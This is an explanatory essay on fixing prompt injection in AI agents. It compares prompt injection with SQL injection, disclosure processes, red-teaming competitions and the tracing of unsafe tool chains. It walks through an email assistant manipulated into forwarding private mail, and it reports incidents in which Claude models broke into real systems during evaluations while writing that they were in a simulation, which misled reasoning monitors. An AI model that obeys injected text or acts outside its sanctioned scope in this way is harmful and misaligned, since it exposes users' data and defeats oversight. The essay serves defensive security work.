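# Remediating behavioural vulnerabilities in AI models such as prompt injection

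## Prompt injection and the ordinary way of fixing software flaws

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model, and doesn't have to steal a password or find a programming mistake. Prompt injection is the leading example of a behavioural vulnerability, a security weakness in how a model responds to some inputs rather than in a faulty line of code. Security teams have an established routine for fixing faulty code, which goes from a private report to a patch and a public notice. People fixing prompt injection usually start from that routine, but it fits some parts of the problem much better than others.

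### One sequence of text

A language model takes a stretch of text and repeatedly produces the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Applications look more structured than this. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "be concise and help with email". The user types a request, and the application may then add material it has fetched, such as a web page or a document.

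Software joins all of this together before it reaches the model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, describes how the program turns a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), into a single run of tokens, with special marker tokens to show where each role begins. In the guide's words, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Different models expect different markers, and a model given the wrong ones performs far worse, because the markers are a convention learned in training. They do not enforce a separation between roles. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many of the security weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

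A model by itself can only produce text. When a developer connects its output to other software, it becomes an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The developer supplies a list of operations and the inputs each one takes. To use an operation, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the operation and its inputs. The application's code then runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

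The model only produces a request to send an email, and ordinary code sends it. Each harmful action therefore passes through code that an engineer can change later to fix a problem. But whatever a tool returns, including text written by people whom neither the developer nor the user has reason to trust, goes into the same sequence as the developer's instructions.

### The email assistant

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against this sort of attack. Their example is an assistant whose user regularly asks it to summarise unread email. An attacker who knows or guesses this sends the user a message with instructions inside. Then:

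1. The user makes the usual request, and the model produces a tool call to fetch recent messages.
2. The application fetches them and adds them all to the sequence, the hostile one included.
3. The model processes the lot. If the attack works, its next output is a second tool call, which forwards the user's private email to the attacker.
4. The application runs that call as well, because it is a valid request for an operation that the assistant has permission to use.

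No component of the application malfunctioned. Email assistants normally fetch and forward mail, and a programmer could review the code for both operations without finding anything to correct.

Shi and colleagues also put the example into symbols, which helps in seeing what a test of it has to measure. Call the user's request *x*, the private data *d* and the hostile text *a*. The model's output is

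*y* = *M*(combine(*x*, *d*, *a*)).

The attack scores 1 if *y* contains the attacker's chosen tool call with the private data in the right format, and 0 if it does not. The attacker cannot edit *x* and does not know *d* in advance, so a good hostile message is one with a high average score across many possible requests and many possible inboxes. Nobody knows the true spread of either, so both attackers and testers approximate it with invented users and invented secrets. The average over those trials is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. One consequence is easy to miss: the hostile email on its own does not settle whether the attack works. The request and the rest of the inbox are inputs too. (DeepMind runs these tests on the bare model. The deployed product has further safeguards around it, which change the rate.)

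Versions of the email case appear across the field. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to deal with the overnight email and ends up sharing bank statements with a stranger. OpenAI warns that such broad requests make the attacker's job easier. In a version from NIST, the hostile message makes the assistant send copies of it to all the user's contacts, so the attack spreads like a worm. Besides data theft, NIST lists attacks on integrity, such as a summary that misreports its source, and attacks on availability, such as an instruction to complete a long, pointless task before answering.

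### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions are hidden in content the model reads while working. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical carriers. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to break its developer's rules.

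A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous. There is some disagreement about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues class them as one type of direct prompt injection. NIST places both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attack". Simon Willison (2024) objects to merging them at all. He uses "prompt injection" only for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters of the model itself.

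Willison's distinction is more useful for remediation because the two problems have different victims and call for different tests. The user of a jailbroken model is the attacker, while the user of the email assistant is the victim. A model can be excellent at refusing harmful requests and still be vulnerable to injection, since a request to forward an email contains nothing offensive to refuse. Shi and colleagues make the same point about safety tests in general, arguing that even a perfectly safe model could follow injected instructions because they look legitimate.

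### Where the name came from

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was asked to translate a passage and instead followed instructions inside it. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after a much older attack called SQL injection. Within days, strangers were publicly manipulating a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, into repeating whatever they liked.

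Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or delete other people's records. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

Willison hoped language models might get something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots and that injection through the data slot still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that the two-slot solution looked extremely difficult,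 if not impossible, on the current architecture.

### The usual life of a software flaw

SQL injection also illustrates the ordinary process well because it has a clean fix. Suppose an online shop sells its software to other retailers, and the page where customers search their orders has this flaw.

The process begins when a security researcher types a fragment of SQL into the search box and gets back other people's orders. The researcher reports this privately to the vendor or, if the vendor does not respond, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard to describe the sequence. The vendor and researcher commonly agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes the flaw while the vendor works on a fix.

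The vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw. An engineer installs the same version, types the same fragment and sees the same orders, normally on the first attempt. The vendor can now rank the report against everything else in the queue.

The flaw then gets an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws, each with its own number and record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations, often including the vendor, assign the numbers. The number identifies the flaw rather than the fix, so a flaw can have one before any fix exists. The rules count flaws in a report separately if someone could fix each of them independently. A request to MITRE, which runs the programme's secretariat, must give the product, the version, the type of problem, a description and a reference.

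Two other schemes are used alongside the number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of weakness, in which SQL injection is number 89. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on a fixed set of questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage follows.

A programmer at the vendor then writes the patch, replacing the pasted-together command with a parameterised query, which may mean changing only two lines. The team adds a regression test, an automatic check that feeds the researcher's fragment to every later version of the software, and confirms that ordinary order searches still work. (A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it.) CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* notes that the researcher may also test the patch before its public release, which is an easy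 way to catch a fix that blocks only the exact input in the report. If a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CVE rules allow either a new number for the remaining flaw or continued use of the old one.

Releasing the fix and publishing the flaw come last, in an order that varies. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives affected users time to install the fix before it publishes the record and a public advisory. An older CERT/CC list puts public awareness before deployment. Neither body treats its list as rigid, and CERT/CC says that phases can occur out of order or recur within a single case. The routine as a whole is still official advice. In July 2026, CISA and international partners told software makers to publish a disclosure policy and set up processes for triage, remediation and CVE numbers, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and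 International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

### Which steps carry over?

Now put the email assistant through the same process.

Discovery and private reporting need little change. OpenAI, for example, pays outside researchers who show a realistic path from an injection to the exposure of user data. But the report also has to include the user's request and the surrounding messages, because they affect the result.

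Prompt injection is harder to reproduce than an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, found by outside researchers, that used a hostile email and worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. If the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries such an attack three times has a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then close a valid report. A single run can confirm the flaw in the shop's search page, but for the assistant the engineer needs to try the attack repeatedly and record the number of attempts and the success rate.

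A prompt injection flaw can in principle get a CVE number, because the CVE rules forbid refusing one merely because the technology is AI. The test of whether flaws can be fixed independently is harder to apply. If two differently worded emails both make the assistant forward private mail, it is hard to say whether they exploit one flaw or two, because there is no line of code to point at. In doubtful cases, the default under the rules is to assign a single number. Severity is also hard to rate, because it depends heavily on what the assistant has permission to do. The same model would be a much smaller problem if it had no tool for sending mail.

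Prompt injection differs most from ordinary software flaws in how it can be patched. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing like the parameterised query may ever exist for language models, and that developers should aim to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Companies do respond quickly to particular attacks. OpenAI describes a "rapid response cycle" in which its own staff look for new attacks and release mitigations before outsiders find the attacks. This resembles patching, but the engineer responsible for the email assistant has quite different changes to choose from. The engineer could remove the forwarding tool, block mail to unfamiliar addresses, or retrain the model to ignore instructions in messages. The first two leave the model as suggestible as before, while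 retraining changes its behaviour, possibly in tasks unrelated to email.

That choice affects how much a regression test can show. After the shop's patch, the database no longer interprets any customer's text as a command, so a passing test on one fragment is good evidence that the patch blocks the others. After retraining, a model may pass a test on the original hostile email and still follow the instructions in a reworded version.

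Releasing a fix is, if anything, easier when the vendor runs the assistant as an online service, because it can change the system for everybody at once. Publishing the flaw is then less useful, since customers have nothing to install, and CERT/CC observes that public disclosure is less common for flaws that an operator can fix in place. Businesses that have connected the assistant to their own mail would still want to know how often the attack succeeds after the change, but an ordinary advisory lists affected and repaired versions and has no obvious place for that figure.

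## How context-dependent model behaviour differs from a software defect

SQL injection and prompt injection both start when a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string, but they differ in what happens to that string next.

### Why the SQL fix works

Before a database runs a query, a component called a parser splits the query string according to the grammar of SQL and assigns each piece a role, such as the operation, the table to search or the value to look for. The database then carries out the resulting structure. The shop's flawed search page adds the customer's text to the string before the parser runs, so a customer who types a fragment of SQL changes the structure that the database carries out.

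With a parameterised query, the parser fixes the command's structure before it receives the user's text. The program sends the command with a placeholder, and the text later fills that placeholder as a value, so it can't become a command. This holds for every possible string, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this fix's success to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. The paper also includes a table of similar confusions from earlier decades and their remedies, in which the remedy for prompt injection is listed as "open".

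A language model, by contrast, converts each token in its string into a list of numbers, using the same conversion table whoever wrote the token. Many layers of arithmetic then combine these numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. No step in this process is a parser, and no step marks any text as a command, so an engineer has nowhere to leave a gap for untrusted text.

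A second difficulty would remain even if the model had a parser. A database can store a customer's text without interpreting it, but an email assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it. The same calculation produces the assistant's tool calls and its summary, but the engineer wants the tool calls to depend only on the user's request and the wording of the summary to depend on the hostile text in the email as well.

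### Attempts to build a separate channel

The markers that show where each role begins are the nearest thing most models have to a separate channel. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well these markers work inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to guess the role from the model's internal numbers. Because the words were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the markers were removed and 85% when the same passages were marked as user text, so the style of the text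 had outweighed its label.

A classifier like this shows what information is present in a model, not necessarily what drives its behaviour. But Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate rose from 2% among the attempts with the least role confusion to 70% among those with the most. In a separate attack on the models' safety rules, rewriting the hostile text in a plainer style, without changing its argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. These results are fairly good evidence that models identify the speaker largely by the style of the text, which an attacker controls.

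StruQ, a defence by Chen and colleagues, comes closer to a parameterised query. According to *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), the application sends its prompt and the untrusted data through separate channels, and training teaches the model to obey only the prompt. The format is strict, but the model's obedience to it still comes from training. A business that rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it this way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that separators, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary".

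*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of numbers and have no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a very low attack success rate, or a future design that enforces a separation.

Would such a design end the problem? Probably not all of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance by ending up in the inputs to a tool. Suppose an email contains only a false account number for a real supplier, and an assistant that pays invoices copies it into a payment. (The parameterised query has the same limit. It does nothing about a customer who types a false address.)

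Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a medical record may be sent to a doctor but not to an employer. They argue that an attacker can always construct a setting in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the norms in response will block legitimate flows. A human secretary faces the same dilemma, so the argument does little to show that models are a special case. It does suggest that some of the risk would remain even if instructions were perfectly separated from data.

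### The NCSC argument

David C's essay of December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turns these technical points into advice. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. SQL injection, buffer overflows and several other attacks work because a system runs data as instructions. Those systems process data and instructions in different ways, so a fix can enforce the difference.
2. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far.
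3. Detecting attacks, marking the data and training the model to prefer its instructions are all attempts to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.
5. Developers should stop thinking of it as a form of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The email assistant fits this description well, since it can open the user's mailbox and a stranger can't. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. David C adds "inherently" because he thinks nobody can repair a language model in this way. He concludes that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use a model.

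The second premise is a little too strong. Models do respond to role markers, and the classifier that Ye and colleagues trained could detect the markers' effect in neutral text. But the style of the text can override that effect when it suggests another role. The argument still holds, because a security team can't rely on a boundary that an attacker can override by choosing different words. The fourth step is a forecast that a new kind of model could prove wrong, but the advice in the fifth step depends only on the fact that no complete fix exists today.

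The NCSC has returned to the subject at least twice since then, with advice that fits the December argument. In May 2026 it co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies reuse the confused deputy in a scenario about an agent that approves purchases, and advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models had acted in unsanctioned ways. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, and formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

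### What changes for the person doing the repair

Before chat assistants became common, Lohn and Hoffman's *Securing AI* (2022), a paper for Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, listed four practical ways in which flaws in machine-learning systems tend to differ from ordinary software flaws. Fixes are harder and often partial, many systems stay vulnerable because the vendor can't or won't fix them, a flaw may affect only one user's version, and demonstration attacks are unreliable outside the laboratory.

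The last item has not held up well. Ye and colleagues cite tests in which human attackers routinely succeeded against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. The other three have held up better, though the details have changed.

An engineer can trace a fault in a shop's search page to a particular line of code. Data shapes a model, so there is rarely a simple, local programming error to correct, as Lohn and Hoffman observe. When a hostile message leads an email assistant to do damage, an engineer can identify the message, the tool that caused the damage and the version of the model, but not the part of the model that is wrong.

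The fault also may not appear every time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give three reasons why an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical: randomness in the model, variation in the other text in its context, and changes in its environment. An engineer can reduce the randomness, though usually not to zero, by setting the model to pick the most probable token each time. The other two are differences in input, so saving the whole context and replaying it with the same tool results can remove much of the apparent unpredictability. Ordinary software has intermittent faults too, for example when the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, so this difference is one of degree.

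Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection because engineers have no way to describe all the possible attacks at once. Attackers can write endless variations of both, but the grammar of SQL covers every hostile fragment of SQL, and a parameterised query makes them all harmless. Nobody has a comparable grammar of persuasive emails. David C therefore warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

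It is also harder to identify which users are affected. With ordinary software, a security team can look up which version each machine runs. Lohn and Hoffman contrast this with a phone whose face recognition adapts to its owner, so that a deceptive image might work on one phone and fail on the next. Even if two customers of an email assistant share the same model, one may have connected a payments tool while the other has not, or their inboxes may contain different things, so the team can't determine who is at risk from the version number alone.

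A software patch can change a few lines and leave the rest of the program as it was, whereas further training changes numbers that the model uses for everything. Training can also be expensive. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 and decided against retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Cheaper kinds of adjustment exist now, but *AI Insights*, guidance that the UK government updated in March 2026, still warns readers not to expect the overnight patches common in other software. This warning applies to the model itself, and a vendor can change a filter or a permission around it much faster.

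The side effects of fixes are the best-documented difference. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle, deliberately misleading noise. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. They add that a defence against one attack can make another easier. A classifier that gets better at spotting hidden tanks may also be easier to fool into seeing tanks where there are none, so it may be sensible not to install a patch.

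Those losses in image classifiers are a poor guide to the size of any losses in current language models, but the same kind of trade-off does occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that defences built on separating data from instructions made agents worse at tasks where the context called for a different response. For example, a model that always ignores instructions in email will fail when a user asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's email.

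Lastly, a code patch stays in the program unless somebody removes it, but a new model may come from a fresh round of training, and behaviour that engineers instilled in the old one may not reappear. According to *AI Insights*, tests and safeguards are "rarely fully transferable between model versions and model vendors". Teams therefore need to retest closed cases on each new version.

### Does the mechanism matter?

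One respectable view is that AI flaws need no special category, even if they differ from software defects. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call this the outcome-oriented perspective. On this view, if a command leaks private data, the product has a vulnerability, whether the attacker went through a database or a language model, because the user's loss is the same.

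This view prevents a vendor from dismissing a report on the ground that models just behave like that, and it matches the way many companies already work. Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Problems that policies defined by a broken security goal were most consistently in scope, at 91%, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking. In their May 2026 guidance, the NCSC and its partners similarly told organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks and not as a separate discipline.

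The outcome of a vulnerability is the right basis for deciding whether a report deserves attention and how urgent it is, but it is much less useful for guiding the repair. For example, two products may leak the same mailbox, one through SQL injection and the other through prompt injection of an AI assistant. One passing test is good evidence that a patch for the first product works, but it provides very little evidence that a fix for the second does.

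The outcome view also requires someone to specify what the product must not do. This is easy for a database of orders, because no customer may see another customer's orders. It is harder for an assistant that can forward mail, because whether it should have sent a particular message depends on what the user wanted. A team that has never written down what its product must not do will struggle to say whether any security property was broken.

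### A weakness to design around, or a vulnerability to track?

Security catalogues distinguish a weakness, which is a type of mistake, from a vulnerability, which is an instance of that mistake that an attacker can exploit in a particular product. SQL injection is a weakness, and a flaw in one shop's search page that allows it is a vulnerability. Some people hold that prompt injection is only a weakness. Every current model is open to it, so on this view developers should design their products to tolerate it rather than record each case.

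The UK government has applied similar reasoning to software in general. Its policy, quoted by Lohn and Hoffman, is not to disclose flaws in products that are "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing a single flaw in such a product brings no security benefit. Opening a ticket that reads "the model is susceptible to prompt injection" would be similarly pointless, because nobody could close it.

A narrower ticket, such as "A message from outside the company can make the assistant forward private mail to an unknown address", can have an owner because it specifies a product, a route and a harm. If the owner blocks mail to unknown addresses, the assistant can no longer leak private mail that way, whatever the model does. The team can also use a record of the case to see what to check after the next model upgrade.

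Lohn and Hoffman reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the UK policy. They argue that customers have more need to hear about a flaw when the vendor can't fix it, because customers carry the risk and decide what to connect to the model. That seems right for prompt injection. The advice to design around prompt injection is good for the class as a whole, but it doesn't justify a vendor ignoring a reproducible report about its own product.

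### Cases from 2026 that were partly ordinary bugs

Several incidents described as prompt injection have turned out to involve a code fault that engineers could fix completely. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) published details of two such cases in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

One vulnerability was in a search tool. When a user asked for hotels in a city, the model passed the city's name to the tool, which inserted it into program code and ran the result. Anyone who could influence the model's output could therefore run their own code on the machine. This works like SQL injection, except that the untrusted input comes from the model instead of a visitor typing into a search box. The developers had foreseen the danger and blocked a list of terms, but the list was incomplete. The fix allows only a short list of safe operations, and users get it by upgrading the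 Python package to version 1.39.4.

The other fault was that a programmer had accidentally labelled an internal function for copying files as a tool the model could use. The function did not check where it was writing, so injected text could make the model copy a file out of the isolated environment and onto the host computer. Microsoft removed the label so that the model could no longer call the function, and added a check on the destination for developers who call it directly.

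Microsoft concludes that these vulnerabilities "aren't bugs in the AI model". That is correct for the purpose of patching, and an engineer could test both repairs without a model by passing the bad value directly to the function. But the model still passed along an attacker's text, and it would do so again with another tool. Accordingly, Microsoft advises developers to treat any tool input the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

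A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed the same pattern. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, lets a programmer keep several working copies of a project. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55607 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code's handling of these copies allowed writing outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it runs commands. To exploit this reliably, an attacker needed the user to download a malicious project containing injected text and run the agent on it. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw. The entry rates it 7.7 out of 10 and lists it under three old types of weakness, which involve file paths, links and operating-system commands. None concerns model behaviour, so someone searching the database for prompt injection by weakness type would miss it. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, likewise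 described the injection as the way in and the tool's assumptions about paths and working copies as the actual bug.

In another case, from June 2026, Microsoft (2026) found that an agent built with AutoGen Studio could both browse untrusted web pages and reach a privileged service on the same computer. The developers dealt with this before any packaged release included the affected part. The general remedy, again an old one, is to make the service verify its callers, even those on the same machine.

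### Sorting a new case

These cases suggest a way for an engineer to sort a new report into code fault, excessive permission, model behaviour or a mixture:

1. Write down the harm and the rule it broke. "The assistant sent private mail to someone the user had not chosen" is enough to work with. If the product has no such rule, its owner has to make one before anybody can judge a fix.
2. Find the tool call that did the harm, and save everything the model had read up to that point.
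3. Take the model out, and send the same call with the same inputs straight to the tool in a safe test environment. If the tool does something that its specification forbids, such as writing outside its folder or running a value as code, the case contains a code fault.
4. Compare the permission with the job. If the product could do its work without that tool, that data or that recipient, the case contains an excessive permission.
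5. Put the model back and run the original request repeatedly, with and without the hostile text. If the harmful call appears much more often with the text, the case contains a fault in model behaviour. If it appears equally often without it, the cause is probably an ambiguous request or an ordinary mistake by the model.
6. Record every fault found, and give each its own fix and its own test.

The hotel search tool fails at step 3, and also at step 5 if injected text reliably steers the model. A patch can fix the code fault without fixing the behavioural one. The email assistant passes step 3, because its forwarding tool is meant to forward mail. The result at step 4 depends on what the product is sold to do. An assistant sold only to summarise mail doesn't need to send any, but one sold to manage a whole mailbox does, and its owner has to narrow the permission or accept some risk.

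Checking the tool before the model also saves work, because a team that starts with the model may spend weeks training it not to make a call that the tool should have rejected from any caller.

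## Finding failures and unsafe chains of tool calls

Somebody has to notice a failure before an engineer can classify it as a code fault, an excessive permission or model behaviour. Companies learn about failures from red teams, bounty programmes, published research and their own logs, and each source misses failures that another might catch. Harmful sequences of tool calls are especially easy to miss because each call may look normal on its own.

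### Red teams

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one part of the material the agent would read. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to contain no hint of the attack.

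Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8,648 successes in all. People kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end, so the competition stopped well before they ran out. The number of failures a red team finds therefore depends heavily on how long it works. It also depends on who takes part, since a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

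Participants in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack. But the rules allowed them to plant text in only one place, and the agent had only one turn to respond, though it could make several tool calls in that turn. This excluded attacks that needed two hostile messages or a second request from the user.

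The instructions given to red-teamers also affect how often their attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They then took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teams and rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking model used these instructions to make 22,500 attacks on five open models. Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Including examples was associated with more successes, and including definitions of harm with fewer.

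These attacks tried to get harmful responses out of models, so the same pattern may not hold for prompt injection. But a team's instructions surely limit what it can find in any exercise. A team told to look for data theft probably won't report that a hostile invitation can delete half the user's calendar. Repeating the exercise with different instructions is an easy way to reduce this problem.

Automated red teams use a model as the attacker. OpenAI, for example, has trained one to attack its own agents. An automated attacker can try thousands of variations overnight and repeat them on the next version of the product, but a person still writes its instructions. It also needs an automatic way to tell whether an attack succeeded. A short program can check whether an agent sent data to a particular address. Checking whether the agent misled its user is harder, so Dziemian and colleagues used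 another model to score answers from 0 to 10. They took the pass mark from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

### Bounties and public reports

A bounty programme pays outsiders for flaws they can demonstrate. Its main advantage is that researchers usually attack the finished product, with its filters and permissions in place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, also run by Gray Swan, for indirect prompt injections against agents in production. Reflection, which developed Beam, is one of the sponsors.

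A competition can count failed attempts because all entrants use the organisers' website. An ordinary bounty programme receives only the attacks that worked, so it can't calculate an attack success rate. Researchers also have little reason to look for vulnerabilities that a programme's rules exclude, and Piao and colleagues found that vendors' policies do not consistently cover prompt injection.

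Published research on one company's agent also helps other companies, since many agents have similar designs. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that published flaws in AI agents within about ten days of one another in July. One team, at Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. It found that another browser extension could fake the click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks, making the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant never checked whether the click came from the user. This is an ordinary code fault, and developers of other browser assistants can check for it directly.

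Public reports come late and tend to concern well-known products. Victims report fewer attacks than one might expect, because most people read only an agent's final answer and won't notice an attack that leaves no trace there.

### Logs

Searching logs of real use can find failures that have already happened, including kinds that nobody thought to test for, but it can't find attacks that nobody has tried. Whether it finds a past failure depends partly on which logs it covers.

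In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a configuration mistake gave them internet access. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set with internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in that set in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

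All of these transcripts came from Anthropic's own evaluations, training and similar work. A company that wants to search its customers' conversations also has to protect their privacy.

Teams can also search the wrong part of a log. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the most worrying of the incidents, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the same behaviours. A team searching logs for harm should start from what the agent did and treat its explanation as secondary evidence.

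### What makes a chain unsafe

Unsafe tool chaining is a sequence of tool calls that does harm even though each call may look acceptable alone. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) makes this more precise by following data from sources to sinks. A source is any tool whose output may contain text an attacker controls, such as a tool that reads email or searches the web. A sink is any tool that can affect security, such as one that sends email or runs code. A chain is unsafe if untrusted content enters through a source and causes a sink to do something the user did not authorise.

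In symbols, a run is a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, where each step records a tool, its inputs and its result:

*s*ᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, inputsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩.

An auditor looks for a source step *i* and a later sink step *j* such that resultᵢ influenced step *j*. The influence is explicit if some of resultᵢ appears in inputsⱼ, even if the model reworded it. The influence is implicit if none of resultᵢ appears there but resultᵢ affected the agent's decision to make the call. For example, a web page might lead an agent to upload its findings instead of processing them on its own computer. The upload could consist entirely of the agent's own work, so searching it for words from the page would not reveal the page's influence.

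The two steps may also be days apart. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent saves a confidential forecast from a document to its memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the note and puts the figures in a report. The log of the second session contains no trace of the original document.

### The email assistant, call by call

Suppose the user of the email assistant asks for a summary of unread mail, and one of the unread messages is hostile. The run might contain three calls:

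| Call | Why it passes a check on its own | Where its inputs came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch unread messages (the source) | The user asked for exactly this | The user's request |
| 2. Search the mailbox for bank statements | The assistant may search the user's mail, and nothing leaves the mailbox | The search term came from the hostile message |
| 3. Send a statement to an outside address (the sink) | The assistant may send mail, and the address is valid | The address came from the hostile message, and the attachment from call 2 |

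The assistant then gives the user an accurate summary of everything except the hostile message.

Suppose the user had typed an accountant's address and asked the assistant to send a bank statement to it. The assistant would have made the same third call, with the same kind of address and attachment. A check based only on that call can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either let the attack through or block legitimate requests too, which would make the product useless for some buyers.

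The two cases differ in where the inputs came from, but many logs do not record this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, points out that a flat log may show that an agent read a web page and later used an email tool, but won't show whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

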